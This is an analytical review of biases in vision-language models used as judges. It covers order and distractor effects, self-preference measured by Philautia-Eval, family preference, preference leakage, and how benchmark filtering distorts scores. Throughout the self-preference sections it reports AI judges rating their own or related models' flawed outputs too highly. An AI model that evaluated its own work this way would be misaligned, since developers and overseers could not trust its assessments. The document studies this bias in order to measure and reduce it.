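Chang and colleagues tested how much this helps by having Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best of eight images and rating its picks with a separate quality model. Comparing pairs in one order achieved 47.7% of the largest possible gain over a random pick. Counting votes from both orders raised this to 56.1%, and their full method, which adds log-odds and has a further rule for inconsistent results, reached 64.2%.

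When a judge sees several images in one message, adding a clearly worse one can change which of the others wins. Chang and colleagues added 50 different worse images to each set, one at a time. The winner depended on which image they added in 34% to 46% of the sets, depending on the judge. When they instead used 50 near-identical copies of a single worse image, the winner varied in only 9% to 18% of the sets. Averaging over different orders did not remove the effect, but showing the judge only two images at a time nearly eliminated it.

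### The same habits in people

Human annotators probably also favour long, fluent and confident answers, but it is less clear how large these biases are in image-based datasets. The informativeness measure can't detect them because it treats the human label as correct, so human bias is zero by definition.

The datasets lean towards longer and more detailed answers. The chosen response is longer in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, where people corrected the responses, and in 59.8% of pairs in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V supplied the labels. Neither figure proves a bias, since a better answer may need more words and corrections often add them.

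Zou and colleagues give examples of individual labelling errors. For a photo of a street lined with flags, the label in VL-RewardBench favours an answer that counts exactly 27 over one that says there are too many to count, although there are clearly far more than 27. In another pair, both answers say to push a red car left to bring it closer to an American flag. The chosen answer adds a longer argument that contradicts this conclusion by placing the flag to the right of the car. Zou and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how often people make such mistakes.

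Plausible arguments can mislead people too, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment showed.

A majority vote among three human annotators has one advantage over repeated verdicts from a single model, because the annotators may have different biases and the vote can cancel some of them. It can't cancel a preference for detail that all three share. Measuring that bias in people would require pairs with known answers in which the longer or more confident response is wrong as often as it is right.

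## Do vision-language judges favour their own answers?

When GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, it rated its own responses highest, at 4.70 out of 5 on average, against 3.95 for the runner-up, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its lead was about one point on helpfulness and on visual faithfulness, but only 0.12 on ethical considerations, where most models scored near the maximum. The higher scores could reflect self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than their quality warrants. But GPT-4V may have written the best responses, since the other eleven were freely available models with roughly 6 to 13 billion parameters.

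Li, Xie and colleagues take GPT-4V's lead as a sign that it can stand in for human annotators. This is circular, because GPT-4V awarded the scores. Its 76% agreement with people on 200 comparisons is better evidence of its general reliability, but not of whether it scores its own responses fairly. If all twelve models appeared equally often, only about 33 of those comparisons included a response from GPT-4V.

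### Two ways to separate preference from quality

One way uses human labels. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a text-only study, start from the responses that people preferred. They compare how often the judge picks such a response when it is the judge's own and when it is not:

self-preference = share picked when the judge wrote the preferred response − share picked when another model wrote it

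For example, suppose people prefer the judge's own response in 200 pairs and the other model's response in another 200. If the judge agrees with people in 170 of the first group (85%) and 130 of the second (65%), the difference is 20 percentage points. A judge that writes better responses will have more pairs in the first group, but that alone doesn't raise its rate of agreement on them.

Answer quality can still affect the result. A strong model may win by wide margins and lose by narrow ones, which makes its wins easier for any judge to recognise. Running other judges on the same pairs would show how much of the difference comes from these margins.

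Multimodal RewardBench has suitable data for testing whether vision-language judges favour their own answers, because the six models that wrote the pairs of responses people compared also judged those pairs. Each model wrote a response in roughly 425 of them. If people preferred that model's response half the time, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±9 points, so a large bias would be detectable but a small one would not.

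The other method needs no human labels. It compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with the scores other judges give them, assuming that the other judges will also score good responses highly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, do this for text-only judges. From the win rate a judge gives its own responses, they subtract the win rate a panel of three other models gives them. The panel (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) chose the same response as people in 74 of 100 pairs.

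One of their comparisons shows why the panel is necessary. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama-3.1-70B, judging the same responses, gave Qwen2.5-72B 50.0%. The difference suggests slight self-preference in at least one of the models, but the panel gave Qwen2.5-72B 54.5%, more than Qwen2.5-72B gave itself.

Chen, Wang and colleagues describe self-preference as a bonus added to the quality gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

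P(judge picks its own response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b))

Here δ is how much better the judge's own response is than the other one, and b is the bonus the judge gives its own response. Self-preference matters most when the two responses are close in quality. If they are equally good, a bonus of 0.5 raises the chance that the judge picks its own response from 50% to 62%. If the other response is better by two points, the same bonus raises that chance only from 12% to 18%.

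A gap between two win rates can also come from random errors. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points on this measure when its responses were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Suppose the panel gave it 8% of the wins. A judge that chose at random would give itself 50% and score 42 points without preferring its own text. If the panel gave a model more than half of the wins, random choice would produce a negative score. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but part of that trend may arise because larger models make fewer errors.

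### How Philautia-Eval works

Studies of vision-language judges have raised this problem since at least 2024, when Chen, Chen and colleagues listed "egocentric bias" among the judges' faults. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work did not properly separate preference from quality. In their method, Philautia-Eval, 12 vision-language models write captions and then judge one another's. The images come from nocaps, a dataset with ten human captions per image.

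1. Each model writes a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, which gives 54,000 captions.
2. Each model scores every caption from 0 to 100, including its own. It does so once with the human captions as references and once without them, which gives 1,296,000 scores. The team rescales these to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each setting, the team averages the scores over all images and arranges them in a 12 × 12 matrix. Each row is an author and each column is a judge.
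4. It standardises each column by subtracting the judge's mean and dividing by the judge's standard deviation. This removes differences in how generous the judges are and how widely they spread their scores. With references, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 and Molmo only 0.490.
5. It then standardises each row in the same way. This removes differences in how good the judges as a group consider each author's captions.

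The diagonal holds the results for models that judged their own captions, which Koyama and colleagues call philautia scores. A positive score means that the model rates its own captions more highly than the average judge does, after both adjustments.

A hypothetical example with three models shows the effect of the two adjustments. Each cell lists the average score, followed by the values after steps 4 and 5.

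| Author | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 → 1.22 → **0.44** | 0.70 → 0.87 → −1.38 | 0.72 → 1.32 → 0.94 |
| Model B | 0.60 → 0.00 → −0.33 | 0.66 → 0.52 → **1.35** | 0.58 → −0.22 → −1.03 |
| Model C | 0.40 → −1.22 → 0.14 | 0.44 → −1.40 → −1.29 | 0.50 → −1.10 → **1.15** |

Model A gives its own captions 0.80, the highest score in the table, but has the weakest self-preference. All three judges average 0.60, but A's scores vary most, from 0.40 to 0.80. A's 0.80 is 1.22 standard deviations above its average, while judge C's 0.72 for the same captions is 1.32 above C's, so by this measure C favours A's captions more than A does.

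Model B gives its own captions only 0.66, but the other two judges rate them at or slightly below their own averages. Model B's result of 1.35 is close to 1.41, the maximum for three judges.

Comparing the unstandardised scores would reverse the order. Model A rates its own answers 0.09 higher than the other two judges do on average, compared with 0.08 for C and 0.07 for B. Standardising is right if A uses the whole scale for every author, but it hides some of the bias if A's scores are spread out partly because it inflates its own.

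### Twelve models and their own captions

All 12 philautia scores were positive, both with and without references. If positive and negative scores were equally likely and independent, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The scores are not fully independent, because each judge's column affects every row, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

| Model | With human references | Without references |
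|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

Self-preference scores were lower with human reference captions than without them for four models, including GPT-4o, but higher for six, even though the references gave every judge the same description to compare against. The standardisation may explain part of this. If references make the judges agree more closely about a model's captions, the standard deviation of that model's row is smaller, so the same gap between its own verdict and the other judges' verdicts produces a higher score.

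Koyama and colleagues single out GPT-4o as having relatively low self-preference. That holds when the prompt includes references, but without them Molmo scores lowest of all, and Eagle2 also scores below GPT-4o. A developer who wants the least self-preferring judge would therefore choose a different model depending on whether the prompt includes references.

Some judges gave high scores to their own captions despite errors in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro described wood in a photo as beehives and added a beekeeper who isn't there. Most judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761 for its own captions. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.940 to a caption in which it had mistaken a bow for a blowgun, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 0.932 to one in which it had called rice crispy balls marshmallows.

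These cases can be explained without favouritism. A model that identifies a blowgun in an image when writing a caption will probably do so again when judging it. The same could happen with correct details that other models miss. All 12 models would then get positive scores, because each interprets images the same way in both roles. One test would be to have DeepSeek-VL2 judge another model's caption that contains the same mistake. If it scores that caption as highly as its own, the cause is the shared misreading rather than authorship.

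### What the philautia score can't measure

The method treats the other judges' average as the correct verdict, with no human standard of quality, so it can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for captions with more detail. A judge that is right when the others are wrong can also look biased.

The score also doesn't measure the size of the bias. If 12 values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, none can be above √11, or 3.32. If 11 judges give an author the same standardised score and the author gives itself a higher one, its philautia score is 3.32 whether the gap is 0.01 or 1, because the last step divides by the spread of the row. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.02 therefore shows that the other judges largely agreed about its captions and that its own verdict was much higher relative to their disagreement, but not how many points it added to its own scores.

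When scores are averaged over 4,500 images, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Publishing the gap in points next to the philautia score would show which biases are large enough to change a ranking.

A single unusual judge can also shift a model's result. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL so low that the entry was −3.25, almost the lowest value possible. This widened the row's range and made the difference between Qwen2.5-VL and the remaining judges look small. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score rose from 0.49 to 0.93, although its own judgements had not changed.

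The results cover only one-sentence captions. These can differ less in style, length and reasoning than longer answers can, so self-preference could be stronger on tasks with longer answers. It could be weaker on questions with a short correct answer.

Scores for single captions also don't directly predict choices between pairs. A judge that adds three points out of 100 to its own captions' scores will change the winner only when the other caption is less than three points better. The same bonus could change many results when the two models are similar, and almost none when one is much stronger.

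### Preference for related models

The off-diagonal entries of the matrix show which other authors each judge favours. Koyama and colleagues looked in two groups for family preference, the tendency to favour responses from related models.

Four of the models build on a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Of the 12 entries in which one of them judges another, 9 are positive. That alone is weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. It is more convincing that, of the 495 possible groups of four among the 12 models, the Qwen-based group had the second-largest number of positive entries.

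The evidence from the LLaVA family concerns one judge, LLaVA-1.5, which favoured the captions of two later models, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses training data from LLaVA-1.5 as well as its connector, which passes image information to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. Koyama and colleagues think this inheritance explains the preference, which is plausible, but they did not check by retraining a model without the shared parts.

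The two groups overlap, because LLaVA-OneVision combines a Qwen language model with LLaVA training data. Model names are therefore a poor guide to which models are related. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they come from different companies. The reason is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, but the two models may have been trained on similar text, or one may have been trained on text generated by the other.

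Replacing a judge with a different model may therefore only exchange self-preference for family preference. For example, a comparison between two Qwen-based models and an unrelated one needs a judge from outside the Qwen family, and evaluators should still check that judge for unexpected preferences.

### Strong models may prefer themselves because they are right

Tasks with known answers test the quality objection more directly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested text-only judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with each pair shown in both orders. More accurate models chose their own answers more often, and were also better at picking the correct answer when only one of the two was correct.

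When the strongest models chose their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But it also chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

Both figures can be true because Qwen2.5-72B's answer was rarely the wrong one in a pair. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses that answer every time. In the other four pairs, it chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. About 96.5% of its votes for its own answers are then correct.

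This counter-argument therefore holds for averages but not for the pairs where the judge has made a mistake. A strong judge may rank models fairly well and still be nearly useless for catching its own errors, which is a problem when developers use one model both to write answers and to choose the best one.

A wrong vote for oneself isn't necessarily self-preference either. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this to four earlier text-only experiments. They kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with one from another model that had also failed:

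self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers to knowledge questions an average 65% probability of being better, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. The 42% reflects poor judging, so only the 23-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original method, and half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. But on the knowledge questions, 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference, and the Qwen2.5 models did so on several tasks. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier studies often attributed it to the wrong models.

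The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are, and because other models decided which answers were inferior for open-ended tasks. But when Roytburg and colleagues allowed only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were consistent with the main ones.

Philautia-Eval has no such control, so the vision-language results may shrink in the same way. The 89.6% figure can't be applied directly, because Philautia-Eval already adjusts for how the other judges rate each model, though not for a model repeating its own misreading of an image.

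### Why a judge might favour its own text

Koyama and colleagues suggest that the cause is familiarity. A VLM writes captions using words to which it assigns a high probability, and it still assigns them a high probability when it judges the caption. Text-only studies, including the one by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, have found that judges overrate high-likelihood text. If vision-language judges do the same, they will favour their own captions even without identifying who wrote them.

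This explanation also predicts family preference, since the same phrases are likely to be familiar to models that share parts or training data. It would be easy to test on the existing captions by comparing those to which the judge assigns equal probability. If the preference disappears, familiarity is the cause. Koyama and colleagues did not report such a test.

A second proposal is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), a text-only study, found that self-preference rose linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own text. The team gave models extra training that made them almost perfect at recognising their own text, and trained them on other properties as a comparison.

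A control by Roytburg and colleagues weakens this evidence. They repeated the test on news summaries with GPT-4, using labels from GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for inferior ones from other models. A general link between recognition and preference could still exist, but GPT-4's votes for its own summaries are not good evidence of it.

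Style and training data probably contribute too. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same "attractive" style. Their measure of self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Rewriting removes both familiar phrases and clues to authorship, so the loss of either could explain the drop.

Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both, though it may not make them fairer to other models. Once two models write alike, each has little basis for preferring its own response to the other's, but both could still favour their shared style over a third model's.

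Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that judges' attention mechanisms give more weight to the judges' own responses. This finding does not explain why, but familiar wording could be the cause.

### Averaging several judges

Koyama and colleagues' remedy, Pomms, combines the scores of several judges. An algorithm adds judges one at a time, and a simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each. The training data is 26,382 human-rated captions from the Nebula dataset, so Pomms needs human labels, unlike Philautia-Eval.

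The table shows how closely each version agrees with people on two sets of captions, measured as Kendall's tau-b multiplied by 100. The last column gives each version's philautia score without references. Each row from the fourth onwards adds one model to the row above.

| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 54.1 | 54.6 | 3.03 |
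| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| + Eagle2-9B | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

Koyama and colleagues recommend the five-model version because its philautia score, 0.15, is closest to zero. They chose it using the same data on which they report that score, so the score would probably be somewhat further from zero on new data. But every version with three or more models scores well below GPT-4o's 1.08, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the five-model version.

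The three-model version seems the better choice. It agrees with people more often than GPT-4o alone does on both datasets, while the five-model version loses 2.5 points on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-model version also needs three model calls per caption instead of five.

Some of the fall in the philautia score follows from arithmetic. Each row of the matrix averages zero, so combining many judges pulls the result towards zero whether or not the judges are right. Combining judges still reduces favouritism when each judge favours a different author. If one of five equally weighted judges adds 10 points to its own captions and the others add nothing, the combined score for those captions rises by only 2 points.

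Averaging can't remove a preference that the members share. Pomms still favoured some models' answers, most of all those of DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL, at 0.67 each. The five-model version includes DeepSeek-VL2 itself and GPT-4o, which favours DeepSeek-VL2's answers. It doesn't include Qwen2.5-VL, but two of its members, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, build on Qwen language models. Family preference may explain both results, although values of this size could also have other causes.

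The evidence is mixed on whether asking a judge to reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning made text-only judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers. By that measure, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning seems to help some judges find the right answer without stopping them from favouring their own wrong answers over those of other models.

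## How do models that help build a dataset change its results?

Li and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the label on about 95% of pairs drawn at random from the five preference datasets behind VL-RewardBench. Its agreement averaged 61.6% on the pairs from those datasets that entered the benchmark. People had confirmed every label in the benchmark, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The main cause is the difficulty filter, which kept a pair only if four small VLMs all contradicted its label.

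### Scores before and after the filter

The table compares six judges on random pairs with the same mix of sources, on the pairs that passed the filter and the human check, and on the reasoning pairs, which had no such filter. The middle column averages each judge's scores on general requests and hallucinations.

| Judge | Random pairs | Filtered pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.5% | 25.3% | 51.1% |
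| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6% | 26.2% | 57.1% |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8% | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.3% | 38.3% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.0% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 61.6% | 64.2% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models in the filter, and it scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs. Its score is above zero because its verdicts vary between runs. If the model guesses at random on a pair, it has a 50% chance of getting the pair wrong in the filter and a 50% chance of getting it right in the test. A score of 19.1% would fit a model that guesses on about 38% of these pairs and is always wrong on the rest.

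The filter also changed how the judges ranked. Molmo-7B, which had no part in the filter, was 3.7 points behind Qwen2-VL-7B on the random pairs but 6.2 points ahead on the filtered ones. A developer who used the filtered pairs to choose between these two models would pick Molmo-7B, even though it does worse on random pairs.

Li and colleagues argue that when several small models fail on the same pair, the cause is probably a fundamental limitation rather than one model's weakness, and they note that much larger models struggle with these pairs too. The scores partly support this argument. On the hallucination pairs, Phi-3.5-Vision scored 22.4%, NVLM-D-72B 31.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.5%, although none of them was used to filter the pairs. But InternVL2-8B scored 41.1% and Llama 3.2 90B scored 57.3%, so models outside the filter varied widely in how often they failed on these pairs.

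A judge that can't tell two responses apart scores about 50%, and 11 of the 16 judges scored less than that on the hallucination pairs. Difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, so something about the rejected responses must lead judges to prefer them. In one pair, the question is how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. The chosen response gives three of each. The rejected one gives two sinks and four mirrors, and adds sensor taps and hand dryers. Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all preferred the rejected response, and Claude's explanation described its additional details as a strength.

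The filter therefore probably selects pairs where common biases, such as a preference for more informative answers, lead judges to prefer the wrong response. This makes VL-RewardBench a useful test of resistance to those biases but a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. Reversing every verdict from Qwen2-VL-7B would give 80.9% accuracy on the hallucination pairs, higher than any of the 16 judges, but only about 33% on the random pairs.

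### Findings that may come from the filter

Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at basic perception rather than reasoning. On pairs that depend on which objects are present or what they are, judges were wrong more than 67% of the time, compared with an average of 41.8% on reasoning pairs. But only the perception pairs had been filtered to keep those that models get wrong.

Without the filter, the order reverses. All six judges in the table did better on the random pairs, most of which probably test perception, than on the reasoning pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on about 5% of the random pairs and 36% of the reasoning pairs. This doesn't prove that reasoning is the weaker skill either, because the random pairs include many easy ones. A fair comparison would need perception and reasoning pairs selected in the same way.

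The filter may also explain why repeated voting made some judges worse. When Li and colleagues used the majority of five verdicts per pair instead of a single verdict, the average score of Qwen2-VL-72B fell by 1.7 points and that of Molmo-72B by 2.6. GPT-4o gained 2.4 points when they used seven verdicts instead of one. Li and colleagues suggest that voting helps only the most capable models. Another explanation is that voting moves a judge towards its usual answer, and the filter chose pairs on which that answer is wrong. On MMRB2, where the filter did not use the labels, voting barely changed the scores of the Qwen3-VL models.

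After being trained to score responses, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B reached 52.9%, 14.7 points above the original model's 38.2%. The original's score was low partly because a related version of the model had helped filter the pairs. Random guessing would have scored 50%, 11.8 points higher than the original. The training may well have taught real judging skill, but testing both versions on randomly chosen pairs would show how much.

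### Wrong labels among the filtered pairs

VL-RewardBench's filter collects wrong labels along with hard pairs, and a formula shows how many. If *e* is the share of source labels that are wrong, *m* the share of mislabelled pairs that pass the filter and *s* the share of correctly labelled pairs that pass, then:

share mislabelled after the filter = em / (em + (1 − e)s)

At the rates in the earlier example (*e* = 5%, *m* = 80% and *s* = 5%), 46% of the filtered pairs would be mislabelled. These rates are invented, but a 5% error rate in the source labels is plausible. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched about 95% of the labels on random pairs, so no more than about 5% can be wrong unless Gemini made the same mistakes as the labellers. If only 2% of the source labels were wrong and the other two rates stayed the same, 25% of the filtered pairs would be mislabelled.

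The human check removed three in four of the 3,785 filtered pairs. This removal rate is consistent with a large share of wrong labels but doesn't measure that share, because the checkers also removed pairs for other reasons. Even small lapses in checking can greatly increase the final error rate. If 46% of the 3,785 pairs were mislabelled and the checkers missed 5% of those, about 87 wrong labels would remain among the final 932 pairs. The error rate would then be 9%, almost twice that of the source datasets.

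The checkers knew from their guidelines that the screen showed the source's preferred response and that a judge model had chosen the other one. This may have helped them find the disputed detail, but it also gave them two opinions before they formed their own.

The remaining wrong labels probably lower the scores of good judges more than those of bad ones. A mislabelled pair passes the filter only if all four small models disagree with the label and choose the better response. The remaining errors therefore tend to be in pairs where the better response is easy to identify, and a judge that chooses it is marked wrong.

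GPT-4o scored 61.1% and Llama 3.2 90B scored 59.5% on the version of VL-RewardBench that Zou and colleagues corrected by hand. Li and colleagues had reported overall scores of 65.8% and 56.2%, so GPT-4o's lead shrank from 9.6 points to 1.7. But the two teams used different judging prompts, so the corrections may not explain the change. Scoring one set of verdicts against both the old and the new labels would isolate the effect of the corrections.

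The corrections need checking too. In the pair about the red car, the label that Zou and colleagues call wrong favours the longer answer, but Li and colleagues print the same question with the opposite label. Either the published data differ from the paper or someone swapped the answers. In the pair about counting flags, Zou and colleagues mark "27" as the human choice but name the other answer in their caption. A second team should review the corrections before others adopt the new labels, though these discrepancies don't cast doubt on all of them.

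*DT2IT-MRM* uses models to correct labels, which brings a different risk. If the models share a bias, their vote can replace a correct label with a wrong one, and judges with the same bias will then seem more accurate.

### Dropping the pairs on which models agree

Hu and colleagues filtered the pairs for three of MMRB2's four tasks. The filter can't concentrate wrong labels, because it ran before the pairs had labels. But it drops pairs on which nine judges nearly always agree, whether the judges are right or wrong.

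Suppose a team starts with 1,000 pairs and filters out the 400 on which the judges agree almost unanimously. People would agree with the judges on 360 of those pairs and disagree on 40. On the other 600 pairs, a typical judge is right 70% of the time and makes 180 errors. The filter makes the test harder, lowering the judge's accuracy from 78% to 70%, but it also removes 40 of the judge's 220 errors, which are ones that nearly every judge makes. A developer who reads only the filtered results would therefore underestimate how often several judges fail together.

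Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter can introduce bias. They argue that a diverse panel and a high threshold limit the filter to "near-trivial cases" and reduce the influence of any single model. The threshold offers more protection than the panel's diversity, which protects against one model's quirks but not against a bias that all nine models share.

MMRB2's reasoning task, which had no such filter, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its judges strongly favoured responses with images. When the correct response was text-only and the one with images had a wrong answer, the nine panel members' accuracy ranged from 10.5% to 58%. If they erred independently at those rates, all nine would be wrong on only about 3% of these pairs. Their errors are probably related, so the true share is likely higher, but the threshold would still keep most pairs that reveal a bias even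 this strong.

The filter could also favour judges outside the panel, since it removes pairs that panel members had mostly judged correctly. The scores show no clear sign of this. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't on the panel, led the next-best judge by 1.1 to 3.9 points on the three filtered tasks and by 9.3 points on reasoning, which wasn't filtered. The next-best judge was a panel member in all four tasks.

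Having people label a few hundred of the dropped pairs would measure the loss directly. If people agreed with the models on all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the models' shared errors would very likely make up less than 1% of the dropped pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could use newer judges in the panel. This would keep the benchmark challenging but change which pairs people see, so scores from two versions wouldn't be directly comparable.

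### When a judge takes a test it helped to label

GPT-4o wrote some of the responses in VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and drafted the labels, and was then evaluated on the same pairs. It scored 70.5%, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64.2%.

A judge that shares the labeller's mistakes can outscore a perfect one. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, while a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labeller scores 100%, although it is right on only 90% of pairs. Partial overlap can be enough. If *c* is the judge's accuracy on correctly labelled pairs and *r* is the share of the labeller's mistakes that it repeats, then:

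observed accuracy = c(1 − e) + re

If a labeller mislabels 10% of the pairs in a dataset, a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that is right on 95% of the correctly labelled pairs and repeats 60% of the labeller's mistakes scores 91.5%, although its true accuracy is 89.5%.

GPT-4o's instructions included the correct answer when it drafted the labels, but not when it was tested. When both responses are correct, that answer can't show which is better, and the guidelines let checkers refer to GPT-4o's verdict. Checkers could also discard a pair if the responses differed only in style.

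A screenshot of the checking interface shows such a case. Both responses correctly identify a map as Mackinder's Heartland model, a theory in geopolitics. GPT-4o's draft rates the second response as superior because it is more comprehensive and detailed. The screen lists Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4o as the models that wrote the responses. If the names follow the order of the responses, GPT-4o rated its own response higher. The example doesn't show what the checker decided, but it shows how a preference for detail, or for GPT-4o's own writing, could enter a label.

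The scores don't show that this happened often enough to matter. On 318 pairs, GPT-4o leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 6.3 points, which is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so the gap could be due to chance. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take roughly 870 pairs, though a test that compares the two judges pair by pair would probably need fewer.

Comparing these results with the rest of the benchmark is more suggestive. On the parts GPT-4o didn't draft, it trailed Gemini 1.5 Pro by 1.7 points on general requests and 4.9 points on hallucinations. Its position relative to Gemini was about 10.6 points better on the reasoning pairs than on the other 932 pairs, or roughly 2.5 standard errors. But GPT-4o may be better at reasoning than at spotting hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini scored only 58.2% on the reasoning pairs, so any advantage doesn't seem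 to extend to the whole model family.

Without collecting new labels, researchers could test whether the drafts caused GPT-4o's lead by comparing its lead on reasoning pairs with one correct response and on those with two. If the drafts caused the lead, it should be concentrated among pairs with two correct responses. If it is just as large when only one response is correct, GPT-4o is probably the better judge of these questions. A stronger test would be to relabel the pairs with two correct responses, this time without using the drafts.

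### Preference leakage

A model can also gain an advantage when the judge that evaluates it is related to the model that generated its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this bias, which they call preference leakage. Their experiments involve only text.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, called a student, on each set of answers. The students started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to reduce the chance that they already had another model's traits. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

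For each student, the team compares the win rate from the related judge with the average from both judges:

relative gain = (win rate from the related judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the mean of this gain for the two students. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that average. The gain for Gemini's student is also 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

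| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Gemini is part of every pair with a high score. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but the score doesn't identify which judge is biased, because one student's wins are the other's losses. If GPT-4o is unbiased and gives each student 50% of the wins, while Gemini gives its own student 70%, the score is about 21%, nearly the same as when both judges favour their own student. Gemini may cause most of the effect, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's.

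Leakage was greater when the generator and judge were more closely related. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% when the same model served as generator and judge, and 19.3% to 22.3% when the generator was a student of the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the two were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from different series by the same company. The score also rose with the share of generated text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

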